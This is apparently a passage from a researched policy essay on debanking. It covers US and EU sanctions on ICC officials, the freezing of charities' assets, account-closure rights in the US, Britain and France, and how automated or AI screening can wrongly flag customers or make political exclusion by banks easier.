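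Regulators turned part of the order into a binding rule in April 2026. The OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) bars officials at the OCC and the FDIC from pushing a bank to close an account because of the customer's views, or penalising a bank because a customer might embarrass it. The rule should prevent another Choke Point while it lasts. It imposes no obligations on banks (FDIC, 2026), so a bank can still drop a customer for its own reasons.

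In October the OCC published its findings on nine large banks, after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes cases on both sides of politics. PNC refused credit to a media company after staff objected to its conservative owners, while Capital One turned away groups that supported abortion rights as well as a gun rights organisation. The head of the OCC called the evidence "irrefutable", but the agency could not say how common the practice was, and some of its cases did not show that politics caused the refusal.

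Experts quoted by Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) suspect political motives behind the OCC's report, but its examples are specific enough to take seriously. In one, Bank of America tried to win back a private prison company after Trump returned to office, although the risks to the bank's reputation had hardly changed. This suggests that banks pay close attention to who is in power. A bank that fears one administration's disapproval of a customer may also fear the next administration's.

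### Sanctions on judges

American sanctions can cut people off from ordinary services in countries where they have broken no law. In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which is based in The Hague and had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. By the end of the year the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors.

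One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, told the newspaper *Le Monde* that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. Some European banks also avoid dealing with sanctioned people, even for payments in euros, because they fear losing access to dollars. An EU law can forbid European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, but by the end of 2025 the EU had not applied it to these sanctions.

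American courts have helped some Americans who work with the International Criminal Court. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the US government from punishing two human rights advocates for assisting the court's prosecutor. The judge found that the sanctions probably violated the advocates' freedom of speech. The ruling did not help the sanctioned ICC judges, who have a much weaker claim to constitutional protection because they are foreigners living abroad.

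### Charities under suspicion

In February 2006 the US Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated possible links to Hamas. A federal judge ruled in 2009 that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant and told the charity what it was accused of. KindHearts still could not operate, and after more than five years it agreed to a settlement under which it gave its remaining money to other charities and dissolved.

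Most charities that work in war zones face less drastic problems. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an American group that campaigns on the issue, two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were common, but only about 6 percent had lost an account.

A bank's suspicion can also come from a private database. HSBC closed the account of London's Finsbury Park Mosque in 2014, saying only that the mosque was outside its "risk appetite". The mosque later discovered that World-Check, a database that banks use to screen customers, had listed it under "terrorism". The label relied on events before 2005, when new trustees took over from a radical preacher's followers. The database's owner apologised in 2017 and paid £10,000, but the mosque could not have corrected the entry without first learning about it.

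### Notice, reasons and a right to an account

A group can't answer an accusation unless it is told the reasons for it. In 2001, the EU froze the European assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because the United Nations had listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the freeze in 2008 because nobody had told Kadi the evidence against him or let him respond. The UN created an ombudsperson's office in 2009 to review such listings, and removed Kadi from its list in 2012.

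Courts can occasionally reverse private decisions too. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks in December 2010, without a court order, after it published secret American diplomatic messages. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to resume payments because the partner had broken its contract. By then, WikiLeaks had started accepting donations in Bitcoin.

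Suppose the health charity's bank wants to close its account. Its protection would depend heavily on the country:

| | United States | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Depends mostly on the contract | 90 days, for contracts made since April 28, 2026 | Two months, if the central bank assigned the account |
| Reasons | Not generally required | Specific and in writing | Required for an assigned account |
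| Right to a basic account | None | Individuals only | Individuals, companies and associations |

The French system would help the charity most, because the central bank can order a particular bank to accept it as a customer. Britain tightened its rules after the politician Nigel Farage lost his account at the private bank Coutts in 2023. He used a data protection request to obtain internal documents that discussed his political views, and the chief executive of Coutts's parent company resigned. A small charity can make the same request, and AI can help it write one, though few customers could attract as much publicity.

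All these protections have exceptions for suspected crime. A bank that has reported a customer to the authorities usually cannot say so, and the OCC warns that banks could use compliance as a "pretext" to hide other reasons. An outside reviewer who can see the secret evidence, as the UN's ombudsperson sometimes can, is therefore more useful than a letter that explains very little.

### Does AI make exclusion easier?

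Automated screening made serious mistakes long before modern AI. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because the credit agency TransUnion had flagged his name as a possible match for people on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Its software compared only first and last names. His class action covered more than 8,000 people, and Justice Clarence Thomas noted that TransUnion could not confirm that a single alert it had sold was accurate. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only the 1,853 people whose alerts TransUnion had sent to businesses had standing to sue for damages over those alerts.

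More accurate software would still flag many innocent people if it were searching for a small group. Suppose a government bans an organisation with 1,000 members and orders a bank with 10 million customers to find them. The bank's AI correctly flags 99 percent of the members and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 990 members and 99,990 other people. Spending ten minutes checking each flagged customer would take almost 17,000 hours. If the bank risks a fine for missing a member but nobody can sue it for a mistake, as in Canada, it has a reason to freeze accounts before checking them.

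AI can also reduce errors. HSBC reported that a system it developed with Google found two to four times as much suspicious activity as its old software, with 60 percent fewer alerts. Google sells the system, but the result is plausible because older software often relies on crude rules, such as flagging every payment above a fixed amount.

Better detection of money laundering does not protect a group that officials want to exclude for its views. Trump alleges in his order that, after the 2021 attack on the Capitol, the government suggested banks look for payments containing words such as "Trump" or "MAGA". A keyword search also catches people who mention Trump to mock him, and misses supporters who use other words. A language model that read the messages attached to payments could identify supporters far more accurately and at little cost, which would make the exclusion more effective.

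### The case for keeping the power

Governments reply that fraudsters and hostile states would also benefit if nobody could freeze an account quickly. Huione laundered money for scammers, and A7 helps Russian companies pay for imports during a war. In such cases, an owner given advance notice could empty the account before the freeze. A foreign government could also fund a protest through the same channels that the protest's genuine supporters use.

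This is a good argument for acting without warning, but not for acting without a judge. In England, magistrates can freeze an account for up to two years without telling the holder first, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the money is criminal. The holder can then ask the court to lift the freeze or release money for living costs. Canada had a similar option. On February 10, 2022, four days before the emergency declaration, an Ontario court froze millions of dollars that the convoy had raised through the website GiveSendGo. The finance department says that only the emergency powers could have ended the blockades. That may be true of the powers to clear the streets, but the Ontario order is evidence that a court could act quickly on the money.
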